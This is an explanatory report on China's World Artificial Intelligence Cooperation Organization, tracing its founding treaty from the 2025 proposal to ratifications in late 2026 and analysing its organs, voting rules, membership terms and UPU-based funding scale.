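# China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization: how it was founded, what it can do, and the dispute over it

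## The organisation and the background needed to follow it

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organisation that China proposed in July 2025 and is setting up in Shanghai. Its founding treaty is the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization ("the Agreement"). Its remit covers only civilian AI. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, lists its purposes as making AI available to all, expanding international cooperation, narrowing the gap between countries that have the technology and those that lack it, and dealing jointly with the risks.

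By early December 2026 states had signed the Agreement and China had ratified it, but nobody had yet shown that the organisation was operating. On 17 June Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was speeding up its preparations (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026). On 16 July, 29 states signed the Agreement in Shanghai. More followed, and by 9 November China's foreign ministry counted 38 "founding members" (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). China's legislature had voted to ratify the Agreement on 6 November, according to the state news agency (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Russia's government accepted it on 18 November (Kazakov, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026).

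China presents WAICO as a response to the Global South, a political grouping of developing countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), these countries had called for help to "bridge the digital and intelligent divide". Critics see WAICO as a project that China alone devised and runs, and some expect China to use it to steer discussions at the United Nations. A third view is that WAICO may have little effect of either kind. Magliveras warns that its future will be in doubt if few states ratify.

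WAICO is easily confused with the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai that has no member states. China proposed WAICO at the conference in 2025, and President Xi Jinping announced its establishment there a year later.

### How a treaty creates an organisation

States create an international organisation by agreeing a treaty that sets out its purposes, bodies and membership rules. The organisation legally exists once the treaty takes effect, usually after four steps.

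A minister or envoy first signs the agreed text. This makes the state a signatory and shows that its government accepts the wording and intends to go further, but the treaty does not yet bind it. The state's parliament, cabinet or head of state then approves the treaty, depending on its constitution. The government must then notify the other states, normally by depositing a formal document with the depositary, which is the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. This deposit expresses the state's consent internationally. The treaty enters into force, and binds the states that have deposited their documents, once there are enough of them and any waiting period has passed.

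News reports tend to use "ratify" for both the vote at home and the deposit abroad. This is usually harmless, but it matters for WAICO because whether the organisation legally exists depends on a handful of deposits.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, a separate treaty that comes up again below, shows how much time can pass between signature, ratification and entry into force. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the European Union signed on 5 September 2024 and ratified on 15 May 2026, twenty months later. The United States signed on the same day as the EU but had not ratified by 23 October 2026. On that date, the database listed no entry-into-force date for anyone, including the EU. This is because the convention enters into force only about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council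 of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

WAICO's threshold is lower. Under Article 15 of the Agreement, Magliveras writes, three ratifications are enough. So how close is it?

China has finished the domestic step. The legislature's one-sentence decision, as printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), approves the Agreement that a Chinese government representative signed on 16 July. It contains nothing about a deposit. In Russia, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a government resolution "accepting" the Agreement and instructing the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, Kazakov reports. Acceptance has the same effect in treaty law as ratification (the Dutch database files both under one letter). The instruction to notify China suggests that the Chinese government is the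 depositary. It also means that on 18 November Russia still had to complete this last step.

If both governments have since completed the formalities, a third ratification would bring the Agreement into force. That could have happened in late November without attracting much notice, so entry into force should be treated as unconfirmed. On 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called China the first state to ratify and said it would keep working to get the organisation running, Yicai reported.

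China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), described the 29 signatories as becoming founding members by signing, but in the terms set out above they were only signatories, and most may still be. The state broadcaster's report, CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), is more careful. It says the Agreement laid a legal foundation for the organisation's formal establishment and later operation, which puts the formal establishment in the future.

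Two governments approved the WAICO treaty at home within about four months of signature, while the European convention had one ratification after just over two years. This difference is weak evidence of greater commitment to WAICO, because the two treaties require different things. CCTV News describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will place no "unnecessary" limits on members' AI development and leave them free to work with anyone else. A state can approve that without changing its laws. The European convention requires its parties to have laws or other measures in place, so a government has to check what it already has before it ratifies.

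### Where else states discuss AI

WAICO joins a crowded field, and most of what is in it does not bind anyone.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly wealthy market economies that does not include China. In 2019 it adopted a Recommendation on AI, which sets out principles for trustworthy AI and is not legally binding. The OECD revised the Recommendation in 2024. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere to it.

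The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in 2020, and the OECD brought it into its own AI work in 2024. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) allowed any country or the European Union to apply if it endorsed the values in the OECD's Recommendation. Membership carried no legally binding rights or obligations. The partnership concentrated on applied projects, such as datasets, tools and reports, and left others to draft high-level norms.

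The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on AI is a binding treaty, and states outside Europe have also signed it, including Canada, Japan and Uruguay. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, two months before WAICO's signing. Magliveras, writing after that signing, wrongly says that no party had ratified. As of 23 October, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and no other ratifications. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

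The convention's official Greek text, the Council of Europe's *Σύμβαση-πλαίσιο του Συμβουλίου της Ευρώπης σχετικά με την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, obliges each party to adopt or maintain measures that identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. But the convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use.

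The AI summits are meetings of governments and companies, held first at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host government decides whom to invite. The summits end in declarations, which are political statements without legal force. China signed the first declaration.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies by a resolution of August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Dialogue) is a meeting open to every UN member, first held in July 2026. Neither can make binding rules, and according to Magliveras, no treaty to regulate AI is under discussion at the UN.

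### Is WAICO the first of its kind?

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, presents WAICO as the first organisation of its kind in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The article's opening sentence drops two of the headline's qualifiers, "global" and "cooperation", and announces the world's first intergovernmental organisation for the opportunities and challenges of AI. This broader claim is harder to defend. The table compares WAICO with earlier forums on the three points that decide whether it was the first.

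| Forum | Founding treaty of its own? | Standing bodies of its own? | Open to every state? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD | Yes, but for economic policy in general | Yes, but not only for AI | No |
| GPAI (2022 terms) | No | Council and secretariat | Only to those that endorse the OECD's values |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes | No new organisation; a conference of the parties | No; others need an invitation |
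| AI summits | No | No | No; the host invites |
| UN Panel and UN Dialogue | No; a General Assembly resolution | Only within the UN | Yes, for the Dialogue |
| WAICO | Yes | Council and Secretariat, once the treaty is in force | Yes, with the Council's approval |

GPAI is the nearest rival, since it dealt only with AI and did so six years before WAICO's signing. Its terms provided for a council of all member governments, a yearly meeting of ministers, and a secretariat that members funded in equal shares. The ministers could expel a member, by a two-thirds vote, for failing to live up to the shared values. Most people would call such a body an intergovernmental organisation for AI. A lawyer probably would not, because no treaty created it and its members had no legal obligations to each other. So Xinhua's broader sentence is true only if "organisation" has its strict legal meaning.

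GPAI and WAICO differ more in how global they are. A government that rejected the OECD's principles could not join GPAI. On Magliveras's reading, the Agreement sets no criteria for joining WAICO beyond the approval of its Council, and in that sense WAICO is open to every country. So far it has 38 signatories, equal to about a fifth of the UN's 193 members. The UN Dialogue is far more global because it admits all 193, but it has no separate legal existence. It is a meeting that the General Assembly set up and could end.

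The Agreement is also not the first treaty about AI. When Albania signed the European convention in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) called the convention the "first-ever" legally binding treaty to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This does not contradict Xinhua's description. The convention gives its parties duties but creates no new organisation. The parties meet in a conference, supported by the Council of Europe's existing secretariat. WAICO has its own bodies, but its members have much lighter duties.

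A fair version of the claim would be that WAICO is the first organisation with its own treaty that deals only with AI and is open to every state. Even this was not yet true when Xinhua published its headline on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing, because the organisation could not exist until three states had ratified the treaty, and none had.

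## From proposal to ratification, July 2025 to November 2026

### Before the proposal

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping put forward in 2023. The Initiative was a statement of how China thought states should govern AI, and it had no treaty, members or staff. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) describe WAICO as an attempt to turn the Initiative into an institution. They identify the Initiative's organising ideas as openness, equality, respect for sovereignty, mutual benefit and development. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, Xinhua reported.

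In 2024 China was the main sponsor of a UN General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building, meaning the training, equipment, data and advice that help a country build and use AI itself. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to a commentary in Guangming Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026). China then published its own plan for capacity building, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All.

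The commentary, published after China's ratification, treats all of this as one steady effort, though it probably looks steadier in hindsight than it did at the time. Still, Chinese diplomats had learned by the end of 2024 that a very large number of governments would put their names to an AI text if it was about capacity.

### The proposal of July 2025

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 in a speech opening that year's WAIC in Shanghai. He argued that AI governance was fragmented and that countries needed to coordinate better, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On the same day, the conference adopted the thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called on all parties to work together on developing and governing AI. According to Guey and colleagues, who worked from the Chinese text, the plan's principles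 are that AI should benefit people, serve development, stay safe and under control, and be fair and inclusive, and that states should respect sovereignty and cooperate openly.

The Action Plan was a statement of policy, not a charter for the new organisation. China had not published a charter and said very little about the body. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the government had given "preliminary consideration" to locating it in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

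Fudan's account lists an audience of more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions, including Amandeep Singh Gill, a UN under-secretary-general, and Dilma Rousseff, president of the New Development Bank. Ministerial-level officials came from over 30 countries. The account says participants "spoke highly" of the proposal and hoped to see the organisation running soon, but it names no government that committed to joining.

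In 2025 China announced that it intended to create the organisation, but it had not put forward a treaty text for anyone to accept or reject. WAIC had no power to approve an organisation, because it is an event without member states. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* says the 2025 proposal "failed to secure formal approval", but there is no sign that China sought approval or was refused it.

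Xi raised the proposal himself on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of economies around the Pacific. He told the other leaders that the organisation should supply the world with AI "public goods", meaning things that every country can use, and that it should do so through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. According to Fudan University, this was the first time Xi had formally put the idea to a multilateral summit.

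In July 2025 China could have let the idea lapse as one of many announcements at a trade and technology conference. Xi's appeal at Gyeongju made failure more politically damaging because the organization was now the president's personal proposal. Officials repeated his three areas of cooperation, "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards", almost word for word in July and November 2026.

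### The press conference of 17 June 2026

The next public milestone came more than seven months later. On 17 June 2026 the State Council Information Office, the Chinese government's press office, held a press conference on a new white paper (an official statement of policy) titled *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*. The paper covered the international order in general, with AI as one topic among others.

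In a widely reported remark quoted by Zhao, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China was speeding up preparations to establish WAICO and welcomed all parties to join in promoting AI for good.

Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's economic planning agency, answered a question about China's work on AI governance. He mostly described China's record, saying it had put forward the 2023 Initiative, run exchanges and training for developing countries, and worked on AI through two groupings it belongs to, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. He also said that China supported the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, favoured open-source development and rejected "closed and exclusive" models. China would host WAIC in July, he said, and looked forward to working with "relevant parties".

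Within the hour, Xinhua reported in a single sentence that China was accelerating "the establishment" of the body (*China accelerates establishment of World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Zhao's longer report has "preparations for the establishment", which is more accurate because in June no state had signed anything and the treaty was not public. On the same day, CGTN still described a "proposed organization" that was "tentatively planned" for Shanghai.

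The reports of the press conference contain no signing date, list of interested governments or draft. In its account, also from 17 June and 29 days before the signing ceremony, Fudan predicted only that preparations would "continue to move forward" during the July conference.

The treaty probably took longer than those 29 days to arrange. A deputy prime minister does not normally fly to Shanghai to sign a treaty until lawyers and other ministries at home have looked at the text, which takes weeks at least. Several governments probably already had the draft when Wang spoke, and "accelerating" probably meant that China was lining up signatures for July.

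### How much of the negotiation was public

Almost none of the organization's institutional structure was in place just before the signing. The best evidence is a paper by Guey and colleagues, who finished a draft in June 2026. Four of the five work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They compared fifteen AI governance bodies and documents and scored each from 0 to 5, giving one point each for a secretariat, a budget, a published charter, voting rules and a settled membership.

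WAICO scored 1, the same as the 2023 Initiative and a BRICS statement on AI governance, which are both only documents. GPAI scored 4. In June 2026, an outsider could see about as much of WAICO as of a communiqué. Guey and colleagues had to assess its purpose from the statement that had proposed it eleven months earlier. They left reports about which regions the invited states came from out of their coding because no official list existed.

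A low score of this kind measures only what was public, and more must have been happening in private. Twenty-nine states signed the same text on 16 July, ten days short of a year after Li's speech, so somebody had already written and circulated it. The Chinese announcements of June and July do not describe any negotiating rounds, and it remains unclear who wrote the first draft, which governments commented on it and whether any of them obtained a change.

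Who wrote the treaty matters to the later argument about who controls the organisation. The critics' description of a one-country project would be close to the truth, at least for the founding, if China drafted the treaty alone and others signed it unchanged, but it would be unfair if Kazakhstan, Brazil or Indonesia rewrote parts of it. The public evidence does not show which happened, but it does show that parliaments, researchers and governments that were not invited could not follow any bargaining that took place.

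### The signing and Xi's announcement

The signing took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened. Wang Yi signed for China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named five of the other signatories: Zhaslan Madiyev, a deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan and its minister of artificial intelligence; the deputy prime ministers of Laos and Pakistan, who are also foreign ministers; Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs; and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in the Russian president's office. Guterres attended, as did representatives of other countries and international organisations.

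Xi announced the establishment of WAICO the next morning at the opening of WAIC and called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who also attended, predicted that WAICO could become a leading international institution. Hours later, a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said China would now work with the founding members to get the organisation started as early as possible, according to Xinhua.

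That work began on the same day. Zhang (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织（WAICO）推进会成功召开*, reported that the NDRC and the foreign ministry convened the signatories in Shanghai. The agenda covered global AI governance, cooperation between industries, and how to build and run WAICO. Chinese officials presented their country's experience with AI, proposed joint work and asked for opinions. The foreign representatives then described the role they hoped the organisation would play, how it should operate and which fields it should work in. Several wanted to take part in ways that suited their own stage of development. Zhang wrote that the meeting reached "broad consensus" and mentioned no disagreement.

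This is the only collective discussion among the signatories that a public source describes, and it took place a day after they signed. They were still exchanging hopes about the organisation's role, so the treaty had evidently not settled it, or not in much detail. New organisations often begin this way, with a founding text that sets up the bodies and leaves the programme for members to decide later. But it means that signing in July committed a government to rather little.

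Most of the governments at the conference did not sign. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended WAIC between 17 and 20 July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). That figure combines states and organisations, so the exact share of states that signed can't be calculated, but the 29 signatories are well under half of any plausible number of states attending.

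### Eight more signatures, and a count that does not add up

Two weeks later, eight more states signed within two days. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names their representatives.

| State | Date | Representative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominica | 30 July | Ambassador to China |
| Brunei | 31 July | Minister of transport and infocommunications |
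| Togo | 31 July | Minister of digital transformation |
| Iran | 31 July | Ambassador to China |
| Sudan | 31 July | Ambassador to China |
| Vietnam | 31 July | Acting head of the embassy in China |
| Georgia | 31 July | Ambassador to China |
| Tanzania | 31 July | Ambassador to China |

(Dominica is the small Caribbean island state, which news reports easily confuse with the Dominican Republic.)

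Chinese officials have counted 38 founding members since at least 3 November, but adding eight to the original 29 gives only 37. Either another state signed without much publicity, or the original 29 did not include China.

The sources differ on whether the 29 countries reported as signing include China. The foreign ministry's account reports Wang Yi's signature first and then, separately, the signatures of "29 countries", naming only foreign countries as examples. This suggests that China was not one of the 29. If so, it was the thirtieth signatory and the total comes to exactly 38. Xinhua's English report gives the figure of 29, says that Wang signed for China, and then refers to "the other countries", which puts China among the 29. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026), published by a body for cooperation between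 China and Portuguese-speaking countries, also includes China in the 29.

The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which cites Reuters, names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists the same six and adds 10 African and 12 Asian countries, for a total of 28. China could be the twenty-ninth, but both outlets introduce their lists with "including", so the missing country could be a different one.

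China was probably one of the 29, since two sources count it among them and the ministry's wording is ambiguous. If so, a ninth state, whose name is not known, joined the later signatories between 17 July and 3 November. A simpler explanation is also quite possible: China was not counted in the 29, and the 38 are those 29 states, China and eight later signatories.

The cluster of eight signings at the end of July suggests a deadline, perhaps a 31 July cut-off for becoming a founding member, but no official announcement gives such a date. Six of the eight governments used a diplomat who was already in China instead of sending a minister, which suggests they were in a hurry. Five of the eight signed at a joint meeting with Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, and the ministry may have found one ceremony easier to organise than five. That does not explain why the other three signed on the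 same day or the day before. If another state signed in August or later and still counts as a founder, either there was no July cut-off or China did not apply it.

### Ratification and the preparations since

China continued its preparations through the autumn. In October it published a progress report on implementation, according to a Guangming Daily commentary that doesn't describe the report's contents. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, told a press conference that China was moving WAICO towards *shitihua yunxing*. The phrase means roughly "operation as an actual entity", which suggests that WAICO was not yet operating as one. Yicai reported that Wang promised a first batch of practical, accessible results as soon as possible, without saying what they would be.

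The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises the legislature's powers between its yearly full sessions, voted on 6 November to ratify the WAICO treaty. Xinhua did not report the vote count. At the same closing meeting, the committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and the Antarctic, revised the Water Law and amended 15 other laws. The ratification decision, as printed in Beijing Daily, contains no reservations, so China accepted the whole treaty without excluding or changing how any provision applies to it.

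Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun presented the vote as proof of China's sincerity about the "preparatory process". Guo said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation with countries of the Global South and on capacity building, and that China hoped more states would join, Xinhua reported. In July 2025 Ma had expected the organisation to begin with technical and ethical guidelines. Chinese officials still mention rules and standards, but they now put training and projects first when they describe its work. China can start offering courses and equipment without the agreement among members that guidelines require.

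The Guangming Daily commentary of 15 November added that China, by finishing its domestic procedure first, had set an example for the other founding members. So far only Russia is known to have followed, accepting on 18 November. News reports up to early December show no approval by any other signatory, including Kazakhstan, whose president spoke warmly of the organisation in July. Four and a half months is a short time for ratifying a treaty, so the lack of approvals is weak evidence that these governments have changed their minds.

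It remains unconfirmed whether China and Russia have taken the last formal step, and whether the treaty is in force.

It is also unclear who will run WAICO. In their November statements, Chinese officials did not name a head or a candidate, describe a selection procedure, give an address more precise than Shanghai, or provide figures for staff or money. An organisation can exist in law before it has any of these, and China may have chosen people and a building without saying so. Until WAICO has its own employees, the work of producing the promised results falls to the Chinese ministries that prepared it.

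## What the founding agreement provides

The Agreement has at least seventeen articles. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised its contents in three sentences on the day of the signing. The main source for the individual articles is Magliveras, whose commentary covers nine of them, quoting a few phrases and paraphrasing the rest. The articles he leaves out (1, 4, 8, 11 to 14, and 16) probably contain the standard provisions for an international organisation, such as its capacity to sign contracts, the immunities of its staff, and the procedures for amending the treaty and settling disputes. The Agreement may therefore contain rules on points he doesn't mention.

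### Purposes and functions

The ministry described WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. "Independent" means that WAICO will not be a UN agency, and its commitment to the Charter's purposes gives the UN no say in its budget, staff or decisions.

Article 2 sets out WAICO's four purposes: to give everyone access to AI, cooperate internationally, narrow the "AI divide" between countries that have the technology and those that lack it, and handle risks jointly. It adds that AI should put people at the centre and be safe, ethical and trustworthy, and that members should create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing it.

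The purposes are broad enough that almost any government could accept them. They still have some legal use, because lawyers interpret the rest of a treaty in light of its purposes. For example, a member might argue that another member's refusal to sell it advanced chips was discriminatory. But Magliveras describes no procedure for hearing such a complaint.

Article 3 covers what the organisation itself does. Its functions are to:

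- match supply and demand among members, through a platform where (for instance) a health ministry that wants software for reading X-rays could find a supplier in another member state;
- improve international cooperation on capacity building;
- align and coordinate members' AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, build consensus on policy, share good practice, and promote interoperability, which means that systems from different suppliers work together;
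- strengthen scientific and technical cooperation and encourage joint work on open-source AI, meaning software and models that developers publish for others to use and adapt;
- promote global AI governance and its convergence with the process at the UN;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

All of this is help, brokerage or persuasion. The third function comes closest to regulation, and accounts of it differ. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists "harmonizing technical standards" among WAICO's main functions, while Magliveras describes the function as aligning and coordinating them. The RCC, or Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, is a body of mostly post-Soviet states, six of which signed the Agreement. Harmonising usually means that everyone ends up with the same or compatible standards, whereas states can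 coordinate by doing little more than telling each other their plans. The RCC's text is a short notice and Magliveras works through the treaty article by article, so his wording is probably closer to the original.

The phrase about strategies, rules and standards predates the treaty. Xi used it at Gyeongju in 2025, and it also appears in a statement by the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. In that statement, the leaders agreed to coordinate all three "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty" and made financial support for members' AI projects voluntary. The governments that signed both texts probably did not think the phrase obliged them to change their laws in one text but not in the other.

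### The limit to civilian AI

Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI. Article 2 has no such limit, as Magliveras points out, so without Article 3's limit, the purpose of dealing with AI's risks might have covered autonomous weapons. States discuss military AI elsewhere, including at the UN General Assembly, where Magliveras counts three recent resolutions on it.

The limit applies only to the organisation's work, so a state can join WAICO without restricting its own military AI.

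Article 3's limit to civilian AI will also be hard to apply, because so much AI has both civilian and military uses. Engineers who have trained a model to find diseased crops in satellite images can retrain it to find vehicles. Magliveras reports no definition of "civilian" and no way of checking what a member does with a model or chips obtained through WAICO. Policing and domestic surveillance seem to fall inside the remit, since civilian authorities usually run them. The most capable commercial models also seem to fall inside it, since a company's general-purpose model is a civilian product even if someone could use it to attack a power grid. Article 3 therefore does not stop members from discussing that danger.

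### The Council and the Secretariat

Article 5 provides for only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Under Article 6, the Council makes the decisions. Its annual plenary session elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The UN also uses this wording, often to mean that regions take turns. Magliveras found no further details on what the chairperson can do and expects them to appear in the Council's rules of procedure.

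The Council may set up subsidiary bodies. It will need some if it wants to develop standards, because ministers and ambassadors who meet once a year can't draft technical specifications, such as one for medical data.

Many larger organisations have a third organ, a board of selected members that meets more often than the full membership. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, has a board of 35 governments. WAICO has no such board unless the Council creates one. The Secretariat would therefore probably make many decisions between plenary sessions, such as which projects to prepare and which suppliers to admit to the matching platform. Magliveras does not describe how members will choose the Secretariat's head, how long the head will serve, or whether the staff must come from a range of countries.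 Article 8 may cover these points, since it sits between the articles on voting and money.

### How the Council votes

Under Article 7, a plenary session can take decisions only if at least two thirds of all members attend. Members first try to reach consensus, which in diplomatic practice means that nobody formally objects. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", they vote, and a proposal passes if two thirds of the members present and voting support it.

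A single member can therefore delay a decision but can't veto it. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, by contrast, works by consensus. Magliveras mentions no weighted votes or special rights for the host, so on paper China has one vote, the same as Laos or Togo.

Fractions round up because anything less than two thirds is not enough. With 29 members, two thirds is 19⅓, so 20 must attend. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, two thirds is 13⅓, so a proposal needs 14 votes. The table, which assumes that nobody abstains, gives the same calculation for three members, the minimum WAICO needs to start, and for 38, China's count of the founding members.

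| Members | Must attend | Votes needed if only that many attend | Votes needed if all attend | Votes that defeat a proposal if all attend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gets lower figures. He writes that with 29 members the votes of "any 13" will carry a decision, and that with three members a single vote could be enough. He doesn't show his working, but he may have rounded down, since 13 out of 20 is 65 per cent, which is too few.

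Magliveras's figures can be right if a member abstains. In the UN General Assembly, "present and voting" covers only members that vote yes or no, so abstentions don't count. WAICO will probably follow the same practice, though Magliveras doesn't quote a definition. If one of the 20 members present abstains, 13 of the remaining 19 votes are enough. But 13 isn't the minimum, because seven votes are enough if ten of the 20 abstain. "Any 13" is also wrong because 13 votes aren't always enough. If all 29 members attend and vote, 13 votes lose to 16.

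The three-member case works the same way. If only two members attend and one votes yes and the other no, the proposal has half the votes and fails. If the second abstains instead, the only vote cast is a yes, and the proposal passes. So one state can decide alone, as Magliveras warns, but only if another state attends and abstains.

Members can also block decisions by staying away. If 13 of the 38 are absent, the Council can't decide anything, including its own budget. Unintended absences may turn out to be a more common problem than deliberate obstruction, because many of WAICO's signatories are small, and small countries often struggle to staff all the international meetings they are entitled to attend. The rules of procedure could help by letting ambassadors in China represent their governments or letting members take part remotely.

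### Starting with three members

Article 15 requires three ratifications, far fewer than some treaties need. The agreement on protecting marine life on the high seas needed 60, according to UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025). States adopted that agreement in June 2023 after nearly two decades of negotiation. It reached 60 ratifications in September 2025 and was due to take effect in January 2026.

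The high threshold made sense there because rules for a shared ocean achieve little if most of the countries using it ignore them. An organisation that offers training and finds partners for projects can be useful with only a few members, so the low threshold is not suspicious in itself.

The agreement gives the first two or three members a lot of influence over how WAICO works. They would make up the entire Council, and they could adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations and set the scale of contributions. Signatories that had not yet ratified would have no vote on these decisions, and after joining they would need two thirds of the votes to change them.

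Magliveras argues that decisions by so few would turn WAICO into a "bilateral arrangement" and defeat the purpose of having an international organisation. He presumes the organisers hope that all the signatories will ratify at nearly the same time, but notes that nothing guarantees this. The early members could avoid most of the problem by postponing the first plenary session until more states have ratified, or by adopting only temporary rules. Magliveras mentions no provision requiring either.

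### Joining and leaving

Article 10 opens membership to all states that the Council approves. Signatories presumably become members by ratifying the agreement, while a state that did not sign can join by acceding to it. If members disagree about an applicant, the voting rule applies, so in a full session of 38 members it would take 13 to keep a country out.

"All states" seems to exclude the European Union as a body, although its member countries could apply separately. Magliveras expects that the EU and some others will never be interested, if only because they already have mandatory rules on AI. But as he describes the treaty, WAICO's members do not promise to follow any particular rules, so a country with a strict AI law could join without weakening that law. If EU governments stay out, their reasons are more likely to be political.

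Under Article 17, a member can leave by giving written notice with a withdrawal date at least a year ahead. It must still meet the obligations it took on as a member, including any unpaid contributions. Magliveras thinks some members may consider leaving if too few others join.

WAICO could survive the loss of one of its first three members. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because the number of parties falls below the number needed for it to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. WAICO's agreement may do so in one of the articles that Magliveras does not describe. He mentions no power to suspend or expel a member, such as GPAI's ministers had.

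### Money

Article 9 gives WAICO three sources of income: members' annual contributions, contributions from outsiders, and "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes the last to mean that WAICO may charge for services, including to countries and organisations outside it.

The Council sets annual contributions on a scale based on each member's class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. Each UPU class stands for a number of units. The UPU divides its budget by the total units of all its members to get the price of one unit, then charges each country for its units. Magliveras counts ten ordinary classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The ordinary classes traditionally range from 50 units down to one, and the class for the least developed countries is half a unit.

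Suppose WAICO had a budget of $10 million and 38 members: one with 50 units, seven with ten units each, fifteen with one unit each, and fifteen with half a unit each. Both the budget and the classes are invented. The total would be 142.5 units at about $70,000 each. The largest contributor would pay about $3.5 million, the next seven about $700,000 each, and the poorest fifteen about $35,000 each.

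Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model. One advantage is that nearly every country belongs to the UPU and so already has a class, which spares WAICO a long argument over what each country can afford. Another may be that it limits China's share of the budget. Contributions to the UN's main budget are based on national income, and China pays about a fifth of the total. Because the United States, Japan and Germany have not signed the Agreement, China would pay well over half of WAICO's assessed budget on the UN's scale, which would help critics who call WAICO a Chinese project.

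The UPU scale is harder on poor countries than the UN's. On the traditional range, its top class pays a hundred times as much as its lowest, while the UN's largest contributor pays about 22,000 times as much as its smallest. This may be why Article 9 also allows the Council to consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. Depending on how freely the Council uses that discretion, the UPU classes could be the actual scale or only a starting point. The UPU has amended its article on the classes before, in a protocol to its General Regulations, and WAICO's drafters will have had to decide whether such changes also apply to WAICO.

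Only members pay contributions, so the first three states to ratify would share the whole assessed budget. This gives a government worried about cost a reason to wait, though outside funding would ease the problem.

Article 9 allows contributions from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other entities, provided that the Council approves them and they do not prejudice, restrict, distort or alter WAICO's purposes or functions.

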